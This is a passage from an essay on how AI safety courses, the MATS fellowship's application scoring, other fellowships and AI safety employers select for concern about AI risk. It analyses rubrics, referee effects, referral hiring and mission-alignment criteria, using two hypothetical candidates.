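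She then asked her friends what they had read before they became convinced. The most common answer was that they had started reading because they had always found the subject important. On the course, she looked for people who had known machine learning before they heard about AI safety, and the three who replied all said that *Superintelligence* had influenced them deeply. Four people are far too few to judge a book by, but their agreement is what Trammell's model would predict, because people whom the book puts off don't usually take a seven-week course.

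In discussions, she found herself acting like someone more at home in AI safety. She used the right jargon, talked about what "we" should work on, and afterwards felt relieved that nobody had noticed. While doing this, she couldn't get at her real doubts, so no argument could change them. She was also afraid of both possible answers. If the danger was real, most of the people who had taught her about AI were wrong, and if it wasn't, a movement she loved had made an enormous mistake and she might have to leave. Her friends told her they would still want her in the group, at least as long as she didn't actively work against AI safety.

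The course didn't change how concerned she was, but it taught her to explain why a very intelligent system wouldn't automatically adopt human values. She had found that her own university's teaching material wrongly claimed it would. A survey that measured only concern would miss what she learned.

Ngo replied that he too found neither book very persuasive, and suggested that she remained unconvinced partly because she was unusually rigorous. He was working on simpler material. He also rewrote a passage in the syllabus after she objected that it described a simple AI agent as deceiving people, when the people had only misjudged what it was doing.

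Others had reached a view and disagreed. For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, Trötzmüller (2022) interviewed 22 effective altruists who doubted that AI could plausibly cause extinction or thought the movement overrated the problem. He recruited them by asking in online groups for people with these doubts, so the interviews can't show how common such people are. Some of them were well informed. About 40% had spent at least 100 hours on AI safety, and a quarter worked professionally with AI.

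Some thought that AI lacked an essential ingredient that evolution had given humans. Others argued that companies would still have people approve an AI's plans, or that great intelligence gives limited power in a world too complicated to predict. Several expected that an AI trying to take over would need so much money, hardware and human help that somebody would notice and stop it, which is close to what Ines thinks. A few of the arguments look weak now, such as the claim that a computer would never give a sensible answer to a complex question.

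Trötzmüller had studied AI safety for about 150 hours and believed the risk was substantial. He found only a few of the sceptics' arguments convincing and did not meaningfully change his mind. In his view, some sceptics had reasoned well, while others relied on points already refuted in material they hadn't seen. He concluded that AI safety needed better communication, and asked readers to treat every argument as a hint about how to improve that communication. That makes sense for sceptics who have missed a good answer. But if organisers also treat disagreement from people with 100 hours of study as a communication problem, they will get better at persuading newcomers without finding out whether the sceptics are right.

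### Complaints about student groups

*University EA Groups Need Fixing* is a harsher criticism, written by a former president of Columbia's effective altruism group after resigning and leaving the movement. It argues that university groups have poor standards of reasoning, that retreats can be manipulative and that paying student organisers may do harm. The post is based mostly on Columbia, and partly on conversations with organisers at other selective American universities.

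*Bad omens in current community building* gives an example from a different university. In the first session of an introductory course, the organisers laid out the basic arguments and invited criticism. When one student raised objections, the organisers thanked him but had no satisfying reply. They spent the following weeks building on the claims he had disputed without returning to his objections. A commenter thought this should worry even organisers whose main aim is to get people into AI safety, since it drives away people who can find a serious objection the first time they hear an argument. The same post mentions a student who liked the ideas but stayed away because she felt she couldn't be only partly involved.

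People who supported university groups replied that they were worried about reasoning too. When screening applicants, they tried to check that each one understood the arguments for their own claims and the common arguments against them. Ines would do well on that check and Karl badly. They admitted that they made mistakes and sometimes knowingly accepted people who didn't yet understand important arguments, because students are still learning. *Potential pitfalls in university EA community building*, a 2023 talk, warned organisers that too much zeal puts off talented people and advised them to focus discussions on finding out what is true.

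Organisers disagreed about whether the syllabus steers people towards AI. A facilitator of an online introductory course didn't think so, since many participants came because of an interest in animals, health or poverty and used the course to compare problems. But participants often asked this facilitator why the movement seemed so focused on AI. Another organiser thought it more honest to tell newcomers about AI risk early, but their group had found its week on AI slightly excessive and made the readings about AI careers optional, while keeping those on why alignment could be hard.

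In 2021 the organiser of the Cambridge course also considered adding a separate programme that would explicitly weigh the arguments for and against AI safety being important. People could join without promising to act within six months, and finishing less worried than before would not count as failing.

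## What fellowship applications measure

Fellowships ask applicants for much more than courses do and reject most of them, so what they measure has a bigger effect on who enters the field. The most detailed evidence is an analysis of five MATS cohorts, written to help design MATS's autumn 2026 admissions. Its 31 parts cover topics from coding tests to referees.

The overview, MATS (2026), is dated 10 May but names no author, and the analysis is not on MATS's own website. The details suggest that someone inside MATS produced it. It mentions a colleague called Sanyu who rescored old applications, and according to the MATS staff profile *Sanyu Rajakumar*, someone of that name runs the application process. Its numbers of fellows and mentors also match MATS's public figures. One part refers to a CLAUDE.md file, which usually holds instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, so AI probably did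 some of the work. A few figures differ between parts, which is a reason to trust the large patterns more than the exact numbers.

### A skill score with no term for concern

In the first stage of applications for summer 2026, applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more research tracks. A language model then screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. In the second stage, a language model graded the remaining applicants' materials, and the score largely decided who could apply to individual mentors. In the third stage, each mentor's team reviewed its applicants and ranked the ones it wanted.

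About three quarters of applicants chose the empirical track, which is for experiments on AI systems. MATS calculated their score like this:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine learning engineering made up half of technical execution, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. MATS chose the main weights by judgement rather than fitting them to data, according to its *Are the composite weights right?* Neither this formula nor the one for policy and governance applicants has a term for concern about AI risk. MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* describes the second formula, which replaces technical execution with analytical communication.

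In earlier cohorts, central reviewers scored "AI safety motivation" alongside research independence, publications and technical execution, according to MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* Mentors' teams did most of the reviewing then, so those scores probably mattered less than the 2026 score. Even so, MATS left motivation out of its main score within months of critics complaining that its fellows didn't care enough about the risk.

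Concern could still affect the score indirectly. MATS multiplied an applicant's research skills score by 1 if their experience was directly relevant to the teams they were applying to, by 0.85 if it was from a neighbouring area and by 0.60 if it was distant. Suppose two applicants both earn 3 out of 4 for everything, but one has worked on AI safety and the other on something unrelated. The first scores 3.0 and the second 2.4 (0.50 × 1.8 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.15 × 3). Mentors have a good reason to want relevant experience, but people who worried about AI early are more likely to have it, so the multiplier probably gives them a small advantage.

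The language model might also give higher marks to answers that sound like the rest of the field. MATS could check this with an audit that changes only the passage about AI risk in real applications. Human reviewers might remember an application they had already seen, but a language model can grade all four versions separately and repeatedly. Auditing the first two stages would take an afternoon and cost very little.

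The skill score predicted mentors' choices fairly well. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* measures this with the AUC, the chance that a random applicant ranked by at least one team had a higher score than a random applicant ranked by none. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.823 for everyone who chose the empirical track, mainly because applicants with low scores rarely reached a mentor. It was 0.678 for the 791 applicants who did reach one.

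Mentors were therefore looking for other things too. MATS's *Convergent & exploratory analyses* found that the typical correlation between a team's rankings and the skill score was only about 0.20. Some teams' rankings followed the score closely, while others ran slightly against it. Teams differed partly because they valued different skills. Interpretability teams, for example, gave a lot of weight to mathematics, while teams working on how to control AI systems preferred software engineering. Mentors could also have been responding to what applicants believed.

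### Agreement with a ranking of risks

MATS wanted to know whether applicants were "working on AI safety for the right reasons", and the application looked for this in three ways. Applicants ranked AI risks, listed the kinds of AI safety activity they had taken part in and said how long they had been involved. The score for how closely each ranking matched the reference one ran from 0 to 100, and MATS called it the theory-of-change score. (A theory of change is an account of how somebody's work is supposed to bring about the result they want.)

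Among the 2,199 applicants with a theory-of-change score, that score predicted whether an applicant was on any team's list with an AUC of 0.646 (95% confidence interval 0.607 to 0.688). The skill score's AUC across all tracks was 0.712, so a single ranking question predicted mentors' choices nearly as well as a detailed assessment of skill. The table divides applicants into fifths by their theory-of-change score. An applicant counts as invited if any team tested, interviewed or ranked them.

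| Theory-of-change score | Average score | Invited | Ranked | Ranked, out of those invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 15.8% | 3.8% | 24% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 18.5% | 5.3% | 29% |
| Third fifth | 69.7 | 26.1% | 8.4% | 32% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 26.9% | 10.5% | 39% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 30.7% | 15.1% | 49% |

Teams were four times as likely to rank applicants from the highest-scoring fifth as those from the lowest. Still, they passed over about 360 of the 423 applicants in the highest fifth and ranked about 17 from the lowest. The applicants they ranked had an average score of about 77, compared with 69 for all applicants.

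MATS concludes that most of the effect comes from the earlier stages, because people with low scores reached the mentors less often, but the table suggests that mentors' own decisions mattered about as much. Applicants in the highest-scoring fifth were about twice as likely as those in the lowest to be invited, and about twice as likely to make a list once invited. The AUC also fell only to 0.612 among the empirical applicants who reached the mentors. Mentors seem to respond to whatever the score picks up when they test and interview people.

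Selectors may simply prefer applicants who agree with them about which risks are worst. But people who have read more about AI safety will know how the risks are usually ranked, and will probably also do better in an interview about AI safety research. Able people may score well because they prepare properly and read the question, which is also why they write good code.

MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* partly tests the last explanation. If agreement with the reference ranking only reflected skills that MATS had already measured, adding the theory-of-change score to the skill score should not have improved the AUC. Among the 791 empirical applicants who reached the mentors, adding it raised the AUC from 0.678 to 0.705, but the confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.006 to 0.062, so the true gain could be zero. Even a real gain might come from other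 abilities that the skill score doesn't measure. A test of research taste (judgement about which research is worth doing) added slightly more than the theory-of-change score, and the coding test added less.

Preparation is harder to test. If mentors were just rewarding time spent around AI safety, applicants who had taken part in more kinds of activity should also have succeeded more often. The number of kinds predicted almost nothing about success, with an AUC of 0.525 among all applicants and 0.518 among the empirical applicants who reached the mentors. MATS's *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* gives 0.572 for that second group, so the exact figure is uncertain, but both are low. Length of involvement predicted success somewhat better, with an AUC of 0.597 among the 1,235 applicants who gave a usable answer.

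This is mild evidence that preparation isn't the whole explanation. But a count gives a serious research programme the same weight as a weekend event, and a person can learn how the field usually ranks risks from a single course or a few podcasts. MATS couldn't look more closely because the application form swapped the follow-up questions about research programmes and courses, which made many of the detailed answers unreliable.

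The theory-of-change score favors applicants who reach a particular conclusion about which risks matter more, not about how likely a catastrophe is. Two people could rank the risks the same way while one puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5% and the other at 40%. So the score can't show that MATS selects for high risk estimates, although high scores and high estimates may well go together.

Comparing an applicant's ranking of AI risks with a reference ranking is also a poor way to tell an informed sceptic like Ines from an uninformed believer like Karl. If the reference ranking puts loss of control over AI first, Ines might put it first too, because it would be the worst outcome if it happened, or near the bottom, because she expects developers to prevent it. Her score would depend on how she read the question, and her reasons would not count. Karl would probably copy the order used by people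 he respects and score in the nineties. Someone who decided after careful thought that AI-assisted dictatorship was the greater danger could score lower than Karl.

### Referees from inside the field

Applicants could name up to two referees, and MATS used AI to sort the referees by where they worked. Having a referee at an AI safety organisation was the best sign that a team would rank an applicant. According to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, teams ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had one and 7.2% of everyone else. These 250 were 11% of applicants but 26% of those ranked.

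Part of that gap is misleading, because people who dropped out early or failed the first screen often had no referees. A fairer comparison is the rate for everyone with two referees of a known type, which was 11.5%, still much lower than 19.6%. The rate was 11.3% for applicants with a referee from academic AI research and lowest, at 4.4%, for those with one from an unrelated industry.

A referee who does AI safety research can judge whether an applicant is good at it, so mentors are right to take the reference seriously. But hardly anyone has such a referee unless they have already worked in or near the field. Ines could be an excellent researcher and have nobody to ask, because she never thought AI risk was a big enough problem to spend a summer on. That would put her at a disadvantage even if no reviewer knew her views.

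MATS calls a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation the easiest sign to obtain of whether a person is in the field, and recommends showing it more prominently to application reviewers. The case for doing so is weak. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* looked at 86 fellows from the previous cohort. Mentors gave those with such a referee an average of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the rest. In a smaller group of 59, knowing about the referee did not improve predictions of mentors' ratings beyond what the central reviewers' scores already provided. If reviewers give these references more weight, they'll make it harder for outsiders to get in and gain little.

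### Mentors' ratings of mission alignment

To find out whether concern about AI risk makes people better fellows, MATS needs to know how well its fellows performed. Its mentors rate each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment. These categories look right for separating skill from concern.

In practice, mentors don't separate the four ratings well. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in the ratings, depending on the cohort, and that mission alignment contributed to it about as much as skill did. Good researchers may really be more committed, but MATS thinks there is a halo effect, in which mentors who are pleased with a fellow rate them highly on everything. If so, a high rating for mission alignment may mean little more than that the project went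 well.

When people argued in 2025 about whether fellows had got worse, Ryan Kidd said that mentors' ratings had gone up. The average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 in all four cohorts that MATS compared, so any rise was small.

Coding ability seems to be the one thing that correlates negatively with mission alignment. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that fellows with higher coding test scores tended to get lower mission-alignment ratings in each of three cohorts, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. MATS describes the correlations between coding and the separate ratings as small and inconsistent. That's fair for the other three ratings, but the correlation with mission alignment was negative every time. With 57 to 71 fellows per cohort, the three results together are unlikely to be chance.

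This could come from the way MATS chose its fellows, and doesn't necessarily mean that good programmers care less about AI risk. Suppose there are 400 applicants, half of them good programmers and half strongly motivated, with no connection between the two. Then 100 are both, 100 only program well, 100 are only motivated and 100 are neither. A programme that admits anyone with at least one of these qualities admits 300 people. Half of the good programmers among them are strongly motivated, but so are all of the weaker programmers, because otherwise they wouldn't have got in. Programming skill and motivation are therefore negatively correlated among the fellows, although they were unrelated among the applicants.

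If that is what happened, earlier cohorts were selected partly for motivation, and some people with modest coding scores got in because they were motivated. This would fit the central reviewers' scores for motivation in at least two of these three cohorts. But the figures can't rule out the simpler explanation.

### The memo on stricter filtering

Some people inside MATS want it to pay more attention to applicants' commitment. Its plans for autumn 2026 included work on "mission-alignment correlation". Chris Ackerman's memo calling for stricter filtering is about fellows who are finishing the programme. MATS's staff profile *Chris Ackerman* lists Ackerman as a research manager who spent 12 years at Google, has been in AI safety since early 2024, and has taught on BlueDot Impact's courses and mentored for SPAR.

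MATS presents the theory-of-change figures as partial evidence for or against the memo, and recommends keeping the ranking question as "a cheap and effective screen". But the figures show only that mentors already tend to choose applicants with high scores, not that those applicants make better fellows or stay in AI safety longer.

The coding test gives reason for caution about the theory-of-change score. In three cohorts, the test predicted who got into MATS with AUCs between 0.70 and 0.78, higher than the theory-of-change score's. But it had no useful relationship with mentors' later ratings of the fellows, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. MATS concluded that it had been selecting people for something that didn't matter much once they arrived, and the analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. MATS hasn't yet checked the theory-of-change score against mentor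 ratings, because the summer 2026 fellows had none at the time of the analysis. They finished in August, so MATS could do it now.

Even then, a weak result would be hard to interpret, because the people MATS rejected have no ratings and those it accepted are more alike than the applicants were. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that everything it measured at the application stage explained 8% to 34% of the variation in ratings, in samples of 55 to 67 fellows. These figures are probably too high, since MATS tested each model on the same people whose data it had used to build the model. How well a fellow does seems to depend a lot on the project and the mentor.

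A strict cut-off on the theory-of-change score would also exclude some applicants whom mentors' teams ranked. If MATS had rejected the lowest-scoring two fifths of applicants in summer 2026, it would have turned away 887 people, including about 40 of the 188 who were ranked. Some of those 40 may not have cared about the risk, as critics of MATS would suspect, but others may have been like Ines. There is no way to tell them apart from the score, so anybody who wants to filter more strictly for concern needs a better measure of it.

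### What other fellowships ask for

Other programmes publish less about how they choose people, but their calls for applications give some idea. These programmes ask for skill, reasons, a motive or agreement with a view, and most ask for two or more of these.

In the call for its January 2027 fellowship cohort, Anthropic says it cares much more about the ability to carry out research than about credentials, and that applicants need no doctorate, published papers or previous experience in machine learning. In an earlier version of the call, from 2026, Anthropic also looked for people "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". This criterion concerns applicants' motives and doesn't specify how likely they must think a catastrophe is.

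Astra is a five-month fellowship in Berkeley run by Constellation, a research centre that hosts many AI safety organisations. The general criteria in Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* are much like Anthropic's. Constellation looks for relevant experience, motivation to reduce catastrophic risks and a wish to work full time on AI safety, and it doesn't require previous experience in the field.

Constellation expects a good deal more from applicants to Astra's strategy and governance stream. *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* says the strongest applicants will have "deep familiarity with catastrophic risks from AI" and reason well about complex issues. Constellation requires two references and encourages applicants to include one from its network. In a forum post about the same programme, it adds that applicants should already have been involved with AI safety and should prioritise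 a career in it. The post says that even graduates of established AI safety programmes often lack the strategic thinking employers want. Oliver Habryka said something similar about MATS fellows.

SPAR accepts projects on anything related to making sure transformative AI goes well. It advises applicants to be specific about their experience instead of just writing "ML experience", which suggests that mentors look mostly at skill and fit.

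The table shows how Ines and Karl would probably do under each set of criteria.

| Criteria | What they ask for | Ines | Karl |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, skill score | Skill | Depends on her research and coding | Depends on his research and coding |
| MATS, theory-of-change score | Agreement | May lose points | Probably does well |
| Anthropic Fellows | Skill and motive | Passes if she is skilled and thinks a small risk is worth reducing | Passes if he is skilled |
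| Astra, general | Skill and motive | As for Anthropic | As for Anthropic |
| Astra, strategy and governance | Skill, reasons and motive | Knows enough, but may not put an AI safety career first | Should fail on familiarity |
| SPAR | Skill, as each mentor sees it | Depends on the mentor | Depends on the mentor |

None of these programmes publicly asks applicants for a risk estimate, and Ines could honestly meet most of the criteria. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, a 0.5% chance of it means about 40 million expected deaths, and someone could reasonably devote a career to lowering that chance. Asking for motivation keeps out sceptics who think the risk is too small to work on, but not necessarily those who think it is small but still worth reducing. It does little to keep out Karl, who really is worried and will say so.

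Published criteria are only a rough guide to how applications are judged, because mentors add their own. On MATS's website, a team working on the mathematical and philosophical foundations of trust in AI looks for philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill, though someone excellent at one and weak at the other could still be acceptable. A team working on AI control wants solid Python and an existing interest in AI safety. An interpretability mentor says it helps if applicants want to use the work for safety. MARS, a research programme in Cambridge, may ask applicants who pass its first stage to spend up to two hours on questions from each mentor, according to Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 4.0 Participant Application*. A mentor who reads those answers alone could favour applicants who believe in AI risk without realising it, and without anyone else noticing.

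Applicants' reasons would distinguish Ines from Karl, but only Astra's strategy criteria come close to assessing them. MATS could assess reasons with a small change to its existing risk-ranking question. After ranking the risks, applicants could write 150 words on why they put the first one first and another 150 on the best argument for putting it last. Reviewers would mark both answers without seeing how well the ranking matched the reference. Ines would do well whichever order she chose. Karl could still copy the ranking, but he would have to defend it and argue against it.

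## How AI safety organisations hire for mission alignment

In 2026 BlueDot Impact asked more than ten hiring managers at AI safety organisations, across technical research, policy and communications, what they needed. They mostly wanted people who could lead work on their own and who "care deeply about AI risk". Few candidates have five years' experience in such a young field, so the managers would accept a strong record in other fields from people committed to the mission.

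Some AI safety organisations with fewer than 50 staff can't match the salaries at big technology companies, so they look for people with a motive besides pay. As evidence of this motive, they want candidates to be able to explain "why this work matters from their own perspective" and, ideally, to have already made career choices that reflect their conviction.

Selecting candidates who can explain the case for working on AI risk could favour different people from selecting those who have made career choices because of it. One candidate might be able to explain why even a 0.5% chance of catastrophe justifies some people spending their careers on preventing it, but never have changed jobs because of it. Another might have left a good job because people they admire were worried, which would count in their favour even if they couldn't say what they were worried about. Career choices are harder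 to fake than words because they involve giving something up. But they show how strongly someone was convinced, not how well they understood the case, and they favour people who were in a position to take the risk.

BlueDot Impact says that employers see its AGI Strategy course as "a strong signal of motivation". It makes this claim while inviting readers to apply and doesn't say how many managers agreed, but the claim is plausible. If employers do treat the course this way, someone who became less worried about AI risk halfway through and stopped attending will lack a credential that others have.

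### Hiring through personal connections

In 2026, two people trying to move into AI safety from operations and technology management ran an interview study on hiring for non-research jobs in the field. They approached about 20 organisations, and their first results come from seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written reply. Most of the organisations worked on governance or on bringing people into the field. The interviewers warned that their own difficulty getting in inclined them to see a problem.

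Nearly everyone interviewed said or implied that organisations usually filled posts through personal connections. They hired people whom staff already knew or had met at a conference, or whom a departing colleague had recommended. Open hiring rounds often brought in few applications, or applicants who didn't know the field well enough.

Employers have more reason to ask colleagues to recommend candidates because other ways of judging strangers have become less useful. AI has made written applications so quick to produce that receiving many of them is no longer evidence of much interest, and a good essay no longer shows that the applicant can think clearly. Employers used to take a fellowship linked to effective altruism as a sign that someone shared their values and knew the basics. This sign has become harder to interpret as AI safety grows beyond effective altruism, and nothing has replaced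 it.

Hiring by referral can favour candidates with shared beliefs even if nobody asks what they believe, because people in AI safety's close social circle tend to recommend one another. As an invented example, suppose 90% of qualified people in that circle are worried about an AI catastrophe, compared with 30% of equally qualified people outside it. If referrals bring in mostly insiders and an open advert brings in mostly outsiders, the referred candidates will be more likely to be worried.

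| How candidates hear of the job | From inside the circle | From outside | Worried candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | 80% | 20% | 78% |
| Open advert | 20% | 80% | 42% |

If the employer then hired purely on skill, and skill were unrelated to worry about AI risk, its hires would have about the same mix of views as the candidates. An organisation run entirely by sceptics would also get 78% if its staff knew people in the same circle. The new recruits would later recommend people they knew, so the pattern could last for years.

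Coefficient Giving pays $5,000 to anyone who refers a candidate it hires, but it also tries to limit favouritism. Its staff can mark most work tests without knowing who wrote them, and it says it doesn't want to base hiring decisions on personal rapport. Blind marking stops staff from giving a friend a better mark than a stranger for the same work, but it doesn't help people who never hear about the job.

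Employers still have good reason to use referrals, because a former colleague knows things about a candidate that two interviews won't reveal. One small research organisation in the interview study had filled its latest operations post through a referral and no longer counted operations hiring among its main difficulties.

Interviewees also disagreed about what to look for in candidates. Some put mission alignment first, because they could teach a newcomer the subject but couldn't easily make that person care about it. Others put professional skill first, and thought that anyone willing to accept the field's pay and uncertain prospects had already shown enough commitment. Some employers could therefore overlook an experienced outsider whom others would readily hire.

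The study also suggests that employers may wrongly assume that applicants who know little about AI safety care little about it. A hospital manager who has never heard of instrumental convergence might care a great deal about preventing a catastrophe, and an applicant who has learned the vocabulary can sound committed without being so. For operations jobs, most employers relied on a practical work test, which does not assess motive.

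### What employers ask for in public

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, METR, Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving all publish descriptions of the people they want to hire. None appears to require applicants to think that a catastrophe is likely. Most ask applicants to care in some way about safety or the organisation's mission, though a few job posts list neither belief nor care as a criterion.

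OpenAI comes closest to asking applicants to believe in AI risk. Its job advert *Researcher, Misalignment Research* suggests candidates who are already "thinking about these problems night and day". The team aims to reduce existential risk from AI. Someone who puts that risk at 0.5% probably doesn't think about it constantly, although a researcher who finds the technical problem fascinating might.

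OpenAI asks for less in other safety jobs. It wants applicants for *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* to be enthusiastic about long-term AI safety and to think deeply about technical ways to achieve it. For *Researcher, Agent Safety Training and Evaluations*, it wants people motivated by the safety of AI agents, "even if your prior work was outside safety or alignment". Someone could meet either standard without expecting a catastrophe.

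Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, lists "a deep interest in AI safety and mitigating potential risks" first among the qualities it looks for, ahead of communication skills and, for technical jobs, machine learning experience. In July 2025, Anthropic's page *Join the team making AI safe* told applicants that its staff "put the mission first" and that interviews would include questions about applicants' motivations. Some of its technical jobs didn't require machine learning experience, and about half of its technical staff had joined without any.

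A company that builds advanced AI and hires for alignment with its mission could turn away people with very high risk estimates as well as people who don't care about safety. OpenAI wants safety researchers who share its mission "to build safe, universally beneficial AGI". Someone who puts the risk from AI at 70% and thinks nobody should build such systems would find that mission hard to share. Anthropic's list of values includes a duty to keep both the possible benefits and the possible dangers of AI in view, which might also put off people who expect only the dangers.

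Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team exists to reduce existential risks from AI, but its published requirements don't mention motive. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) lists a degree or equivalent experience, three years in software or machine learning, and experience of working with research teams. The company prefers people who have already worked on safety research, which could still favour those who worried about AI risk early, as it does in fellowship applications.

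METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do on their own, wants an engineer with at least eight years' experience to run its cloud computing. It lists familiarity with "the wacky world of AI safety" only as nice to have, and describes its purpose as finding out "whether" the most advanced models pose a significant threat to humanity (METR, 2026). Ines could want a reliable answer to that question as much as anybody, so an employer that frames its mission this way can ask applicants to be committed to it without requiring them to believe that AI poses such a threat.

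In some job adverts, METR asks applicants to be committed to its mission or to understand it. An older advert, *Technical Recruiter*, included motivation by the mission under "culture fit", and in *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, METR asks researchers to understand how a project serves the mission. According to METR's *Careers* page, applicants may take a coding test, work tests and interviews, and then spend about two days working in the office. This trial shows how well someone works, and it also gives future colleagues time to notice whether the person talks about AI as they do.

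The UK AI Security Institute has less freedom to add unwritten criteria. In a job advert for research on AI threats, it explains that Civil Service Commission rules require its published list to include every interview criterion. An interviewer who marked a candidate down for their estimate of AI risk would be breaking those rules unless the estimate was on the list. The rules don't prevent bias in how interviewers judge the listed qualities.

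In *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a job listing for one of its research teams, the AI Security Institute asks for scientists who can "identify flawed arguments, and poke holes in safety claims". The first requirement would suit any careful reasoner, but the second covers only skill in doubting that a system is safe, not skill in doubting that it is dangerous. This makes sense for people who check AI companies' assurances, though habitual worriers may find the skill easier to demonstrate. The institute considers training at a programme such as MATS useful but not essential. Its *Careers* page puts more emphasis on motive, saying that "mission-first owners" thrive there.

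### How one funder's demands vary by job

Coefficient Giving looks for different kinds of mission alignment in different jobs. In its listing *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Strategic Communications*, which closed in January 2026, it preferred but didn't require an interest in the issues raised by advanced AI. For the chief of staff job in *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*, it wanted someone excited about reducing catastrophic risks and committed to the team's goals.

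In *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, Coefficient Giving sought people to choose which technical research to fund. It wanted applicants with well-thought-out views on the "sources and severity of catastrophic risk" and on the cases for and against various lines of research. At the time, the team had three grantmakers and expected to give away more than $130 million in a year, or over $40 million each. The team planned to rely heavily on its grantmakers' personal views, often about entire research agendas.

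Ines meets this criterion as written, because believing the risk is small is still a view on its severity. But a funder who thought she was wrong would be giving her tens of millions of dollars to spend according to that view. The funder therefore has an unusually strong reason to screen applicants on their conclusions. Doing so would have unusually wide effects, because grants determine which organisations can hire anyone.

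In a larger round in 2026, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, Coefficient Giving looked for people who had spent time on catastrophic risks, were motivated to work on them, and could "find the best arguments for and against a proposition". Karl is motivated but would struggle to find the best arguments on both sides. Ines would do this well, and would also count as motivated if she thought a small risk was worth reducing. Since applicants needed both motivation and skill with arguments, the round should have been more open to informed sceptics than its emphasis on motivation suggests, provided that selectors took the two criteria equally seriously.

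### The dispute over alignment among people who hire

People who defend hiring for alignment are often more concerned about dishonesty and office politics than about candidates' estimates of AI risk. A participant in an online discussion about hiring argued that, as organisations grow, some employees start doing what is good for themselves and bad for the organisation, such as exaggerating their results, asking for staff they don't need, or picking projects that look good now but will go wrong after they have moved on. People who want the organisation to succeed are less likely to do this. The worry seems especially reasonable in AI safety, where results are hard to check.

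But this is an argument for hiring people who care about the organisation's own purpose, whether or not they share a wider outlook. The same participant accepted that some employers should look beyond effective altruism, and gave the example of Wave, which mainly hires people who believe in its mission but don't belong to the movement. The participant doubted that looking beyond the movement would add many candidates for organisations whose missions are closely tied to it. Someone who thinks their employer is helping to save the world might also feel justified in exaggerating its results to a funder.

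Employers who put skill first think low pay already keeps out people who don't care about AI risk. This is believable at a small nonprofit, and perhaps at the AI Security Institute, where most offers for the research posts fall between £65,000 and £145,000. It is much less believable at METR, which advertises base salaries of about $286,000 to $503,000 for technical staff. Good engineers have plenty of reason to apply for those jobs even if they are indifferent to AI risk. As pay rises, employers who want people motivated by the mission need another way to identify them.

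The strongest practical complaint about hiring for mission alignment is that it shrinks an already small pool of candidates. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving staff member wrote in spring 2026 that the funder regularly hired fewer people than planned and had extended a deadline because too few had applied. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, so an empty post can leave a lot of money unspent.

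Tests of motive may not have caused this shortage. Readers argued mostly about experience. One thought Coefficient Giving needed people with about six years of work experience and a focus on AI safety, and had stopped urging friends to apply for jobs like these. The staff member replied that many of the jobs suited recent graduates and named four colleagues who fit that description. Another reader noted that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford. Coefficient Giving may be losing at least as many candidates because of their credentials, or because they assume they won't qualify, as because of their beliefs.

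A former manager of an AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand defended a smaller pool of candidates, arguing that an organisation will have to limit how far it promotes someone who doesn't share its values or understand its strategy, which could make the working relationship awkward. This matters little for an accountant who is happy to remain one, but another AI safety employer may later hire the same person for a job they don't suit.

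Strict screening can also leave an organisation short of experience. People in the interview study said the field is young and lacks staff who know how governments and ordinary businesses work. At one organisation, people without an operations background were running operations, and others had to correct their work. Another hired a senior professional who had never worked in AI safety but learned enough within weeks to make the organisation much more efficient.

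A reader of the study doubted that people could usually pick up the background in weeks without a lot of individual mentoring. The interviewees disagreed about research managers. Some thought a good project manager could learn the background quickly, while others thought one would struggle. Both views could be right for different jobs, since someone can learn to run an AI safety group's finances without being able to judge its research. Nobody has systematically compared how people hired for commitment and people hired for skill turn out.

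Similar thinking among staff is harder to guard against, because an employer may not notice it. Staff who recruit their acquaintances and then test them for alignment will tend to hire people who agree with them about much more than the mission. Defenders of hiring for alignment can reply that people who agree get more done, as Cremer conceded.

How much harm this agreement does depends on the job. It matters little if an organisation's accountants all think alike, but far more if everyone who estimates the danger or decides which research to fund has the same blind spot. An employer could therefore ask all its staff to care about the organisation's purpose, and also ask those who judge the risk to make the best case against their own estimate.

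## What organisational economics says about matching workers to missions

AI safety employers who hire for mission alignment mostly hope to get people who will work hard without much supervision. Economists have a standard model of why this might work, and several groups have tested it. Economists use the term "motivated agent" for a worker who gains something besides pay from the organisation's success, such as a doctor committed to saving lives.

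### Why caring can replace a bonus

Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), imagine an employer who hires a worker for a project that will either succeed or fail. The project is more likely to succeed if the worker tries harder, but the employer can't observe the worker's effort. The employer can only pay a fixed wage, plus a bonus if the project succeeds.

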